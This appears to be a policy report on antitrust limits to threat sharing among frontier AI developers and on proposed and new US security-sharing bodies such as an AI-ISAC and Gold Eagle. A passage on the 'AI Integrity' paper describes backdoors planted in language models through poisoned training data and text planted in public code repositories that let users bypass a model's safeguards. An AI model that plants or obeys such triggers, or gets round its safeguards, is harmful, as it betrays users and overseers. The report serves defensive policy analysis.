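
Disclosing release dates can have a similar effect. Suppose Alder can pay an extra $50 million to release a model in June instead of September. If Birch releases in June and Alder doesn't, Alder will lose customers worth $200 million. Alder thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch will release in June, so waiting has an expected cost of $100 million, and Alder plans to spend the $50 million. Then someone from Birch mentions at a safety meeting that Birch's model won't be ready before September. Alder saves its $50 million, and customers wait three more months for a better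 model, even though the two companies never agreed to delay.

With different numbers, the same remark could increase competition. If Alder had put the chance of a June release at 20%, waiting would have had an expected cost of only $40 million, and Alder would have waited anyway. News that Birch would certainly release in June would have made Alder hurry. Courts therefore look at the facts of each exchange.

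The example also shows why the risk is higher when there are few companies. With six developers, Birch's date can change Alder's plans, but with 50 it would hardly matter because somebody else would probably release in June. Six companies can also keep to an unspoken understanding more easily, since each will notice who breaks it.

Current, company-specific data is riskier for the same reason. Alder could have learned almost nothing about Birch's next move from last year's industry average. Sharing data on things other than selling prices can also be risky. In 2001 a federal appeals court allowed a case to proceed against oil companies that had exchanged detailed information on what they paid their professional staff.

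Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition by their object or effect. A company that tells a rival its future plans may break the rule even if the rival says nothing in return. Article 101 allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed, at technical meetings, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted other parts of their technical cooperation, such as common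 quality standards for the cleaning fluid.

### The official comfort for security sharing

A US company unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, requested a letter about an exchange of security information. Its members would compare security practices and report weaknesses in particular products, and the manufacturers would take part so they could fix those weaknesses. Later, members might also share news of attacks as they happened.

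The Department of Justice (2000) replied that it was not inclined to object. It relied on several assurances from EPRI:

- everything exchanged would relate directly to physical or cyber security
- members would not disclose their prices, capacity or future plans
- nobody would recommend for or against a vendor's products, and each member would make its own purchasing decisions
- any company directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms

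The department thought these limits should be enough to avoid any threat to competition. It added that the exchange might even help competition if it cut security costs and customers got some of the savings.

In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission extended this reassurance to every industry in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. Lawyers had been advising some companies not to share information with competitors. The agencies said they did not believe that antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

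They gave three reasons. Companies almost always share threat information to protect their networks. The information is technical, and the fingerprint of a malicious file has little in common with a price list or a business plan. Sharing it is therefore unlikely to help anyone raise prices or reduce quality or innovation.

These assurances are limited. The agencies called the analysis "intensely fact-driven" and had reviewed only one security exchange, EPRI's. They warned that a company could not use sharing as a cover for fixing prices or dividing markets. The Justice Department also kept the right to sue EPRI if its exchange harmed competition in practice, and neither document binds private plaintiffs.

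EPRI's assurances also fit frontier developers less well than power companies. The department relied partly on a ban on "future product innovation discussions", but a warning about what an unreleased model can do is partly such a discussion. EPRI's exchange was open to the whole industry, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has six members and several conditions for joining. An excluded developer could argue that its rivals get jailbreak warnings it needs to compete. The Forum could defend conditions about safety practices more easily than a refusal to admit a competitor that meets them.

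### General guidance that the agencies have withdrawn

The agencies have withdrawn most of their broader advice on collaboration since 2023. That year they dropped decades-old safe harbors for exchanging information, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The best-known safe harbor came from guidance on health care, though companies in other industries relied on it too. It protected surveys of prices and pay if a third party ran the survey, the data was more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the total.

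On December 11, 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted three to two for the withdrawal. The agencies said the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). They told businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead. Melissa Holyoak, one of the dissenting commissioners, warned that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

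The Department of Justice and the FTC have not yet issued a replacement. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should contain, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The loss to frontier developers is real but fairly small. The agencies did not withdraw the 2014 statement, although it quotes the 2000 guidelines at length and so rests partly on withdrawn advice. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) explains that the agencies also said they would not judge collaborations any differently. The main safety zone in the 2000 guidelines covered only collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of the market, so the leading AI developers would almost certainly have been too big to use it.

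### Five exchanges, from low risk to high

The grades below apply these principles to AI. No court or agency has ruled on any of the five.

| Exchange | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators | Low | Facts about an attacker reveal little about prices or plans |
| A jailbreak and its fix | Low, if each company decides for itself what to do | The companies could drift into agreeing how much safety to offer |
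| A joint ban on accounts suspected of distillation | Medium to high | Competitors would be agreeing to refuse service, possibly to another competitor |
| Unreleased capabilities and training schedules | High | Rivals would learn one another's future products |
| An agreement to delay a model | Very high | Customers would have less to choose from, whatever the motive |

**Attack indicators** are the type of information the agencies were considering in 2014. When Alder sends Birch the address of a server that steals passwords, Birch learns nothing about Alder's business except that someone attacked it. The 2015 Act's exemption also applies.

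**A jailbreak and its fix** are technical information too, and they mostly concern models that customers already use. The antitrust risk comes from what the companies do after sharing them. If Alder and Birch agreed that neither would install an expensive filter until the other did, they would be restricting competition on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program to do something similar with pollution controls. The carmakers settled the case without admitting the accusation. Alder should therefore send the fix and leave Birch free to install it, improve it or ignore it.

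**A joint ban on suspected distillers** is riskier because an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a boycott, and courts condemn some boycotts outright. Sharing information before a ban is easier to defend. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about contractors who were using fraud to get more cement than they were entitled to. If Alder tells Birch that 500 accounts paid with the same stolen cards, and Birch checks its own records and bans the accounts it finds breaking its terms, their position is much like the cement makers'.

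If all six Forum members instead agreed never to serve MiniMax, they would be cutting off a competitor together. They could defend the ban by arguing that MiniMax had cheated, and a court might well take that seriously. But a joint ban based on a mistake would leave an innocent business without any of its main suppliers. If each company checked the evidence separately, one of them might notice the error.

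Information about **unreleased capabilities** is difficult to share because the same sentence can contain a safety warning and a trade secret. Suppose Alder finds that a model still in training can carry out a hacking campaign without help. Birch needs to know what the danger is, how to test for it, and which safeguards worked. Alder can leave out the model's name, its scores on other tests and its release date, which Birch doesn't need, but Birch will still learn from the warning how far Alder's research has got. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and consider why Alder sent the warning. Sharing a **training schedule** is harder to justify because it does little to help defend against an attack.

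**An agreement to delay a model** resembles an agreement to cut output, which courts usually condemn outright. Even under the rule of reason, a safety defense would have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price for a job, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. They might have a stronger defense for a short pause to fix one specific flaw that would harm their customers, since they could argue that the fix improved the product.

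### The waiver request and the subscribers' suit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He wrote that the US government should mediate or at least enable talks between the companies, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

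Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Amodei and Altman could both be right, depending on what the companies discuss. The companies don't need a waiver to compare methods for testing a model's hacking skills, but they would be unwise to discuss how long each will wait before training its next model.

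On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent subscribers nationwide. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption.

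Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent.

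To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement and that it harmed competition. Several executives endorsing an idea in public may not amount to an agreement. But the suit could discourage companies from asking for legal clarity, because lawyers who see such a request used as evidence may advise their clients not to make one.

As reported, the suit concerns the pace of development and does not challenge exchanges of jailbreaks or server addresses. It could still discourage those exchanges. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand records of contacts between the companies, which may lead safety staff to write less to one another.

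### Opposition to an exemption

Amodei's request met opposition. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the companies' efforts "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That report described the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

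In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of antitrust experts on whether the law should give special protection to competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

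The Chamber chose the experts, did not name them alongside their answers, and did not report how many took part. It did not ask them about threat sharing, though their preference for guidance over legislation may well extend to it. Neither Hawley, Ferguson nor the administration said that companies should stop warning each other about attacks.

### A bill that covers both sharing and delay

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or help each other with listed AI security risks. These include theft or distillation by companies under the control of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a serious loss of human control over an AI system. A separate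 clause would let companies agree to delay or limit a model, but only after they tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they mean to reduce and how.

Unlike the 2015 Act, the bill would cover dangerous capabilities directly, without requiring an attack on a computer system. Its list of information that companies may not exchange also omits customer lists and "future competitive planning," which are both on the 2015 Act's list.

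Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. That could be hard to prove when the risk is distillation, which the sponsors put first in their announcement. A plaintiff would surely argue that protecting the developer's revenue was a substantial part of the purpose.

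The clause on sharing also excludes boycotts, so a joint ban on suspected distillers would remain risky. The companies might try to use the other clause by describing the ban as a limit on a model's "use" and notifying the department first. The bill would keep those notices secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late.

The bill had not become law by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. Congress had not enacted any such exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

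### Is antitrust law really what stops developers from sharing?

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave the most direct evidence that it is by telling Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article that makes the fullest case for the bill. According to the article, employees of leading developers often say in private that company lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the developers don't work together more.

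The lawyers' caution is reasonable. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't stop a customer or a state from suing, and the September suit shows that a plaintiff can file a case based on little more than press reports. A business review letter often takes months. Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for joint research ventures that notify the government, but Just Security considers that arrangement a poor fit for engineers who need to call a counterpart about an urgent problem. In cybersecurity, the 2014 statement did not reassure companies, and Congress followed it with the 2015 Act.

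The Just Security article was written by supporters of the bill who had drafted their own legislative proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. It overstates the problem in claiming that US companies are not working together against distillation, since Bloomberg had reported in April that three Forum members were helping each other detect it. Meserole's account is more precise. He says the companies talk about finding distillers but not about what to do next. Discussing a response could turn evidence sharing into a boycott, so the lawyers seem to have set the limit in roughly the right place.

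There is also good evidence that companies exaggerate the antitrust barrier. Just Security concedes that existing law presumably allows some sharing about AI security risks. Banks have exchanged warnings since 1999. Neither the agencies' 2014 statement nor Just Security cites a lawsuit against anyone for sharing threat information. Six frontier developers have signed a sharing agreement without a new exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

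A developer that doesn't want to tell its rivals about an embarrassing jailbreak can also use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders can't check whether its lawyers really objected. Either legal caution or a desire for secrecy could explain why the Forum's published examples include no capability warnings. Such warnings carry more legal risk, but they also reveal information that a company may prefer to keep from its rivals.

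The Forum could help settle the matter by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. The request could describe how the Forum would pass on a warning about an unreleased model and ask whether the department objects. A wait of several months matters little to an organization that has existed since 2023, and the department publishes both the request and its answer. A favorable answer would remove one of the companies' best reasons for not sharing such warnings.

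Competition law is mostly a perceived barrier to sharing attack indicators and ordinary jailbreaks. Developers face real legal uncertainty about capability warnings and joint action against distillers, so guidance would help most there. An agreement to delay a model carries a fairly clear legal risk, which better guidance on threat sharing would not resolve. Congress would have to decide whether to allow such agreements between competitors.

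### Safeguards for meetings and warnings

Developers can lower the risk without waiting for Congress. A lawyer can approve a written agenda before each meeting, attend it, and stop the discussion if someone brings up prices, customers or release dates. The companies can keep minutes as evidence of what they discussed. This works well for a monthly meeting on jailbreaks, but an urgent warning can't wait for a meeting, so it has to fall into a category the lawyers have already approved.

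Companies should also choose carefully whom they send. A security engineer who doesn't know the release schedule can't reveal it, and one who has no say in product planning has less opportunity to misuse what a rival reveals. The Schiff-Banks bill would put a similar condition on its exemption by requiring recipients to have reasonable internal controls on how they use the information.

A neutral intermediary is most useful for capability warnings. Alder could send its findings to a center's staff, who would remove its name, the model's name and any dates, and then give every member a test for the dangerous ability. The staff could hold the warning for a few days and combine it with similar ones, so that its timing revealed less. With six members, some would still guess the source. An outside laboratory might be more credible as the intermediary than the Forum, which the six companies oversee.

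Using an intermediary does not make an illegal agreement legal. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Toys "R" Us had organized a boycott among toy makers by passing assurances from one to another. A center's staff could do the same by telling each developer that the others would ban an account if that developer banned it.

Aggregation, which means publishing totals or averages in place of each company's figures, suits statistics better than warnings. To block a server, Birch needs its exact address. But a center could safely publish how many jailbreaks its members found in a year, or how long they typically took to fix one, if enough members contribute. If only Alder and Birch report, and their average time to a fix is ten days, Alder can use its own time of six days to work out that Birch took 14. With six contributors, Alder can work out only the average of the other five.

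## The proposed AI-ISAC and the federal bodies set up since

Since July 2025, the US government has had a plan for an AI-ISAC, which could act as such an intermediary, but by early December 2026 it had not announced the center's opening. In the meantime it had set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, and a White House task force on AI security. Neither gives frontier developers a channel for warning one another about attacks on their models.

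### What the Action Plan proposed

The AI Action Plan directs three federal bodies to establish the center: DHS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The center is meant to promote sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across "U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", in wording that Cybersecurity Dive quoted in February 2026.

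That sentence does not mention frontier developers. The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as banking, energy and water, and AI is not one of them. A developer might qualify through the information technology sector, and Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government. But the wording would also fit a center whose members are banks and hospitals. Developers might then take part only as suppliers, as they would at FS-ISAC, and not see the members' alerts.

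The plan is just as vague about what counts as a threat. Cybersecurity Dive gives sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models as examples of what the center might warn about. The first two are attacks made with AI, while the third is a weakness in AI itself. Few reports would interest both a hospital deciding which emails to block and a developer deciding which jailbreak to test.

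The AI-ISAC would also be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. If someone attacked a bank's AI system, the bank could report the attack to FS-ISAC, the AI-ISAC or both, so the two centers would need to agree on which of them warns which organizations.

### A draft memo in February 2026

The fullest public update came on February 3, 2026, more than six months after the Action Plan, when officials had still not settled who would run the center. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options was going through the agencies and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said the most important thing was to find the right balance between government and industry leadership.

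Andersen didn't want the center to duplicate what companies already had. He also wanted to get it right so that the industry would not feel a need for "a separate, parallel group" later. But by then the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had been operating under their own agreement for ten months. A government center would have to work with the Forum or offer something it lacks, such as classified intelligence or a place for xAI and smaller developers.

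That spring, officials became preoccupied with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models. Two sources told Axios that CISA played a secondary role in the response (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). One unnamed industry source told Axios that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the staff who had left included experts in AI security. Andersen, by then acting director, insisted that CISA was ready to play a leading role in the administration's work on AI security. DHS could still open an AI-ISAC, but it would need analysts with the skills that CISA had been losing.

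### Other designs for a center

Researchers and advocates have meanwhile proposed several alternatives. They disagree mainly about who should belong and how close the center should be to the government.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want DHS to set up an AI-ISAC through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Their paper is about tampering with models, for example by planting a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase sets off. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards.

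These examples give rival developers a good reason to share information. Developers collect much of their training data from the same public sources, so 250 poisoned documents could reach several companies at once, and the first to notice could warn the rest. An intelligence agency might also learn that a foreign service was planting such documents before any developer found them. But the experiment used models much smaller than today's largest, so applying its result to those takes some extrapolation.

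The broadest support for sharing comes from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda by researchers at the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organizations. They conducted structured interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at an expert workshop. More than 20 people contributed. Participants ranked possible areas of work by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

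The lower rank for cost-effectiveness makes sense, because it is harder to get rivals to trust each other with their weaknesses than to find good editors for a public library of security guidance, which came first on that list. Both ranks are opinions about what a dedicated system could achieve, so they don't show that existing systems have prevented attacks.

The agenda discloses several financial interests. Irregular sells security tests and assessments to frontier developers, and two of the authors founded it and own shares. Its staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure names several recommendations that could bring Irregular business, including specifications for *red-teaming* (attacking a system to test its defenses), which came second in cost-effectiveness. Information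 sharing is not among them, so there is less reason to suspect its result. RAND also gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method could favor the companies involved.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has proposed an AI threat *fusion center*, an office where people from different organizations pool what they know. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that measures designed for hacking will not suit the next dangers. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and agencies have had plenty of practice sharing information about them. Biological attacks are rare, the intelligence about who might attempt one is highly classified, and the government has no established way to discuss it with AI companies. Hersman cites a 2025 test on which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but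 notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposes instead making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reported in August that the sector would include model developers, data centers, chips and the platforms that run AI at scale. Companies would get access to federal help, much of it free, such as incident response and tailored threat intelligence. This would not create an ISAC, but it would remove the awkwardness in the Action Plan's wording, because developers would belong to a critical infrastructure sector.

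| Design | Members | Host | Scope | Link to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan | Critical infrastructure sectors; no express mention of frontier developers | DHS, with two other federal bodies helping to establish it | AI security threats, loosely defined | Balance with industry still undecided in February 2026 |
| *AI Integrity* center | Frontier developers and national security agencies | Set up through DHS | Threat intelligence, above all on tampering with models | Exchange in both directions |
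| Field-wide agenda | AI developers, other industry and government | No single host in its summary | Threats, incidents and security lessons | Government takes part and also shares classified intelligence |
| Threat fusion center | Government and frontier developers | A new center | Serious misuse, including biological threats | Very close, because much of the intelligence is classified |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | Developers, data centers, chip makers and platforms | CISA as lead agency | Cyber and physical attacks on the AI industry | Federal services and tailored intelligence |

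A broad membership suits some threats better than others. Data center operators need to know about physical attacks, since Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's facilities, but they have little use for the text of a jailbreak. If a sector-wide center sent the jailbreak to everyone, the text could leak from many more places, and hardly any of the additional recipients could fix a model. A sector-wide center would therefore need small groups inside it, like FS-ISAC's communities of interest.

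Trust may be a bigger problem than membership. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, then let the company restore them at the end of the month. Anthropic disputed the decision and said a narrow jailbreak had prompted it. Hersman called the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, and wrote that trust between them was running low. A structured center might have given them the same facts.

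But the episode also gives developers a reason to avoid a center run by a federal agency. A developer that reports a jailbreak in its own model could now be ordered to withdraw the model. The 2015 Act limits what regulators can do with shared indicators, but it may not cover jailbreaks. FS-ISAC passes a member's information to the government only if that member agrees, and developers would probably accept that arrangement more readily than one with an agency in charge.

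### Do the existing centers already do this?

The IT-ISAC, the technology sector's center, thinks the government should not create a new center for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is useful partly because it looks at all the threats to its members together and helps them decide which matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums where members discuss AI threats, and ISACs exchange intelligence through a national council. The government can already share what it knows about these threats with the existing centers.

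The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new center could compete with it for members and fees. Its argument still works well for attacks made with AI. If criminals use a model to write convincing emails to bank employees, FS-ISAC can warn the banks much as it would if a person had written the emails. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance made a similar point in CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. He said it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing", but he left open the possibility that AI would change it fundamentally.

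Fewer companies could use reports of attacks on the models themselves. Suppose Alder finds 300 documents that someone planted in public code repositories to make coding models write insecure programs. Most technology companies could do little with the list, but the few that train large models would need both the list and a way to test their own models. Alder would also want to know which competitors would receive the report and what they might do with it.

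The IT-ISAC's article is about "AI-driven threats" and does not discuss jailbreaks, poisoned training data or stolen weights. Supporters of a new center can therefore argue that existing ones were not built to capture failures specific to AI across competing developers. This is persuasive about what the centers do now, but it does not establish that a new organization is needed. The IT-ISAC could create a closed group for developers, with its own rules and access list, so that they would not have to set up an office, contracts and a secure platform. Six of the developers already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum.

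New ways to report AI-specific flaws are also appearing outside the ISACs. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw or incident. The site produces a standard, machine-readable report and can send it to the model's developer, a government agency, an incident database or others. This partly makes up for STIX having no place for models and prompts. FLARE-AI mainly helps people reach someone who can fix a flaw, and it does not give developers a place to discuss in confidence why their safeguards failed.

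No group yet includes all the main US developers and has staff who can check a report by testing it on a model. An AI-ISAC could do both, but so could the IT-ISAC or a larger, better-funded Forum. The IT-ISAC would probably have to hire people who understand how models fail, and the Forum would have to admit, or at least warn, companies outside its membership. Adapting either one might still be quicker than waiting for the administration to choose among the options in its memo.

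### Gold Eagle

The administration did move quickly on a narrower problem. By 2026, people using AI were finding software flaws faster than developers could sort and fix them. Different people often found the same flaws, as Calif and OpenAI did in PHP.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to keep participants from duplicating each other's software scans, find and verify flaws, and help prioritize fixes and distribute patches.

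The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in and prioritizing flaws. The Treasury Department manages it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Treasury is an unusual choice for this work, though large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

The reports come in through a platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CyberScoop and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* both misspelled the name as "VINTS" after a press call. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps people who find flaws work with the companies that have to fix them.

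CISA already used VINCE for ordinary flaws. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), CISA describes Gold Eagle as software that takes in reports of flaws people find with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Gold Eagle therefore adds automated sorting to the existing disclosure system.

Suppose Alder's newest model finds a flaw in an open-source library that banks and water utilities both use. From what officials and the institute have explained, the report would go through roughly these steps:

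1. Alder submits the flaw through the platform. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description, a demonstration if possible, and what an attacker would need. Alder can use a pseudonym and ask the center not to give its contact details to vendors.
2. Software checks whether the flaw looks real and combines the report with any duplicates. If Birch's model has found the same flaw, the engineers have one case to deal with instead of two.
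3. Engineers from industry and government decide how urgent the flaw is and work on a fix. The government could add what it knows about hackers who target water utilities, which Alder could not see.
4. CERT/CC can bring in the library's maintainers and the companies that use the code, and agree with them on when to publish.
5. The clearinghouse sends the patch and instructions to the people who run affected systems. In July, a senior official told The Record that administrators were still building a way to distribute details without leaks.

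If an attacker were already using the flaw against a utility, the utility would report the attack separately, because Gold Eagle does not replace the channels for reporting incidents.

CISA planned to launch a successor to the platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026, and to accept vulnerability reports only through it after November 17. People can still use the older portal to reach CERT/CC.

### Will anyone send their flaws there?

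The White House's announcement gave no figures for reports received, flaws fixed or companies taking part. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found that the government had explained very little about how the clearinghouse would work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the publication that officials should record a baseline immediately, or nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped. The executive order does not require results to be made public, so even a yearly count like the one that revealed the decline of CISA's free exchange may not be published.

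Moussouris saw real value in a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, the company that broke the PHP embargo, thought the worry about false reports was a bit outdated because companies had become much better at using AI to tell real flaws from imaginary ones. But PHP's security team still had to sort through many invalid and duplicate reports.

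But Gold Eagle could have spared the team that work only if it had received the reports first. Lorenc expected most people to keep reporting to the maintainers and to use the clearinghouse for flaws that need national coordination. The more serious PHP flaw seems an obvious case for such coordination, yet Calif and OpenAI reported it directly to the PHP team.

If many reports arrive, CERT/CC may not have enough people to handle them. Moussouris warned that it lacked the funding for a program of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive wrote that reports could wait weeks or months for an analyst. Such delays are especially harmful now. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found in March 2026 that patches came an average of seven days after attackers had a way to exploit a flaw. As unpatched flaws accumulated, VINCE would also become a more attractive target.

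Companies also had little guidance on what to send. As of late July, the administration had not said what confidentiality protections would apply or how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The 2015 Act offers some protection, since a software flaw fits its definitions well. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act expired. Wiley suggested that the terms of participation could protect companies if the Act did not.

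Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, a firm that secures AI-written code, saw no need for the clearinghouse. He said Congress had already given this work to CISA and the government should rebuild that agency instead. Moussouris thought Treasury lacked the right mission and relationships, whereas researchers and software makers had trusted CERT/CC for decades. Private organizations have also started similar projects, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, so they have reasons to prefer private efforts. But Lorenc still thought the government had an important role in telling people what to do about a flaw. A small utility may not know that it uses the affected library, and no vendor of that library is likely to tell it.

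### A separate channel for dangerous models

Executive Order 14409 also created a way for developers to tell the government about the hacking ability of unreleased models. The NSA and other agencies were to develop a classified test, and the NSA's director would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

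This comes closer to the Frontier Model Forum's "capabilities of concern" than anything in Gold Eagle does. If Alder found that a new model could run a hacking campaign without help, it could show the model to the government without revealing its progress to Birch. Officials who had tested models from several developers might also notice a spreading danger before any one company could.

Birch would learn of the danger only if the government passed on a warning. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the testing process is classified, so agencies might have to remove some detail from a useful warning before sharing it. The test also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, which supports Hersman's complaint about solutions tailored to cyber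 threats.

### The task force without CISA

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI's security risks. Geller (2026) reported the next day, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that it would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who leads the Pentagon's work on technology, is a vice chair.

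Clayton said members created three subcommittees at the first meeting. One coordinates with private infrastructure operators, another deals with incident reporting and response, and the third examines law enforcement.

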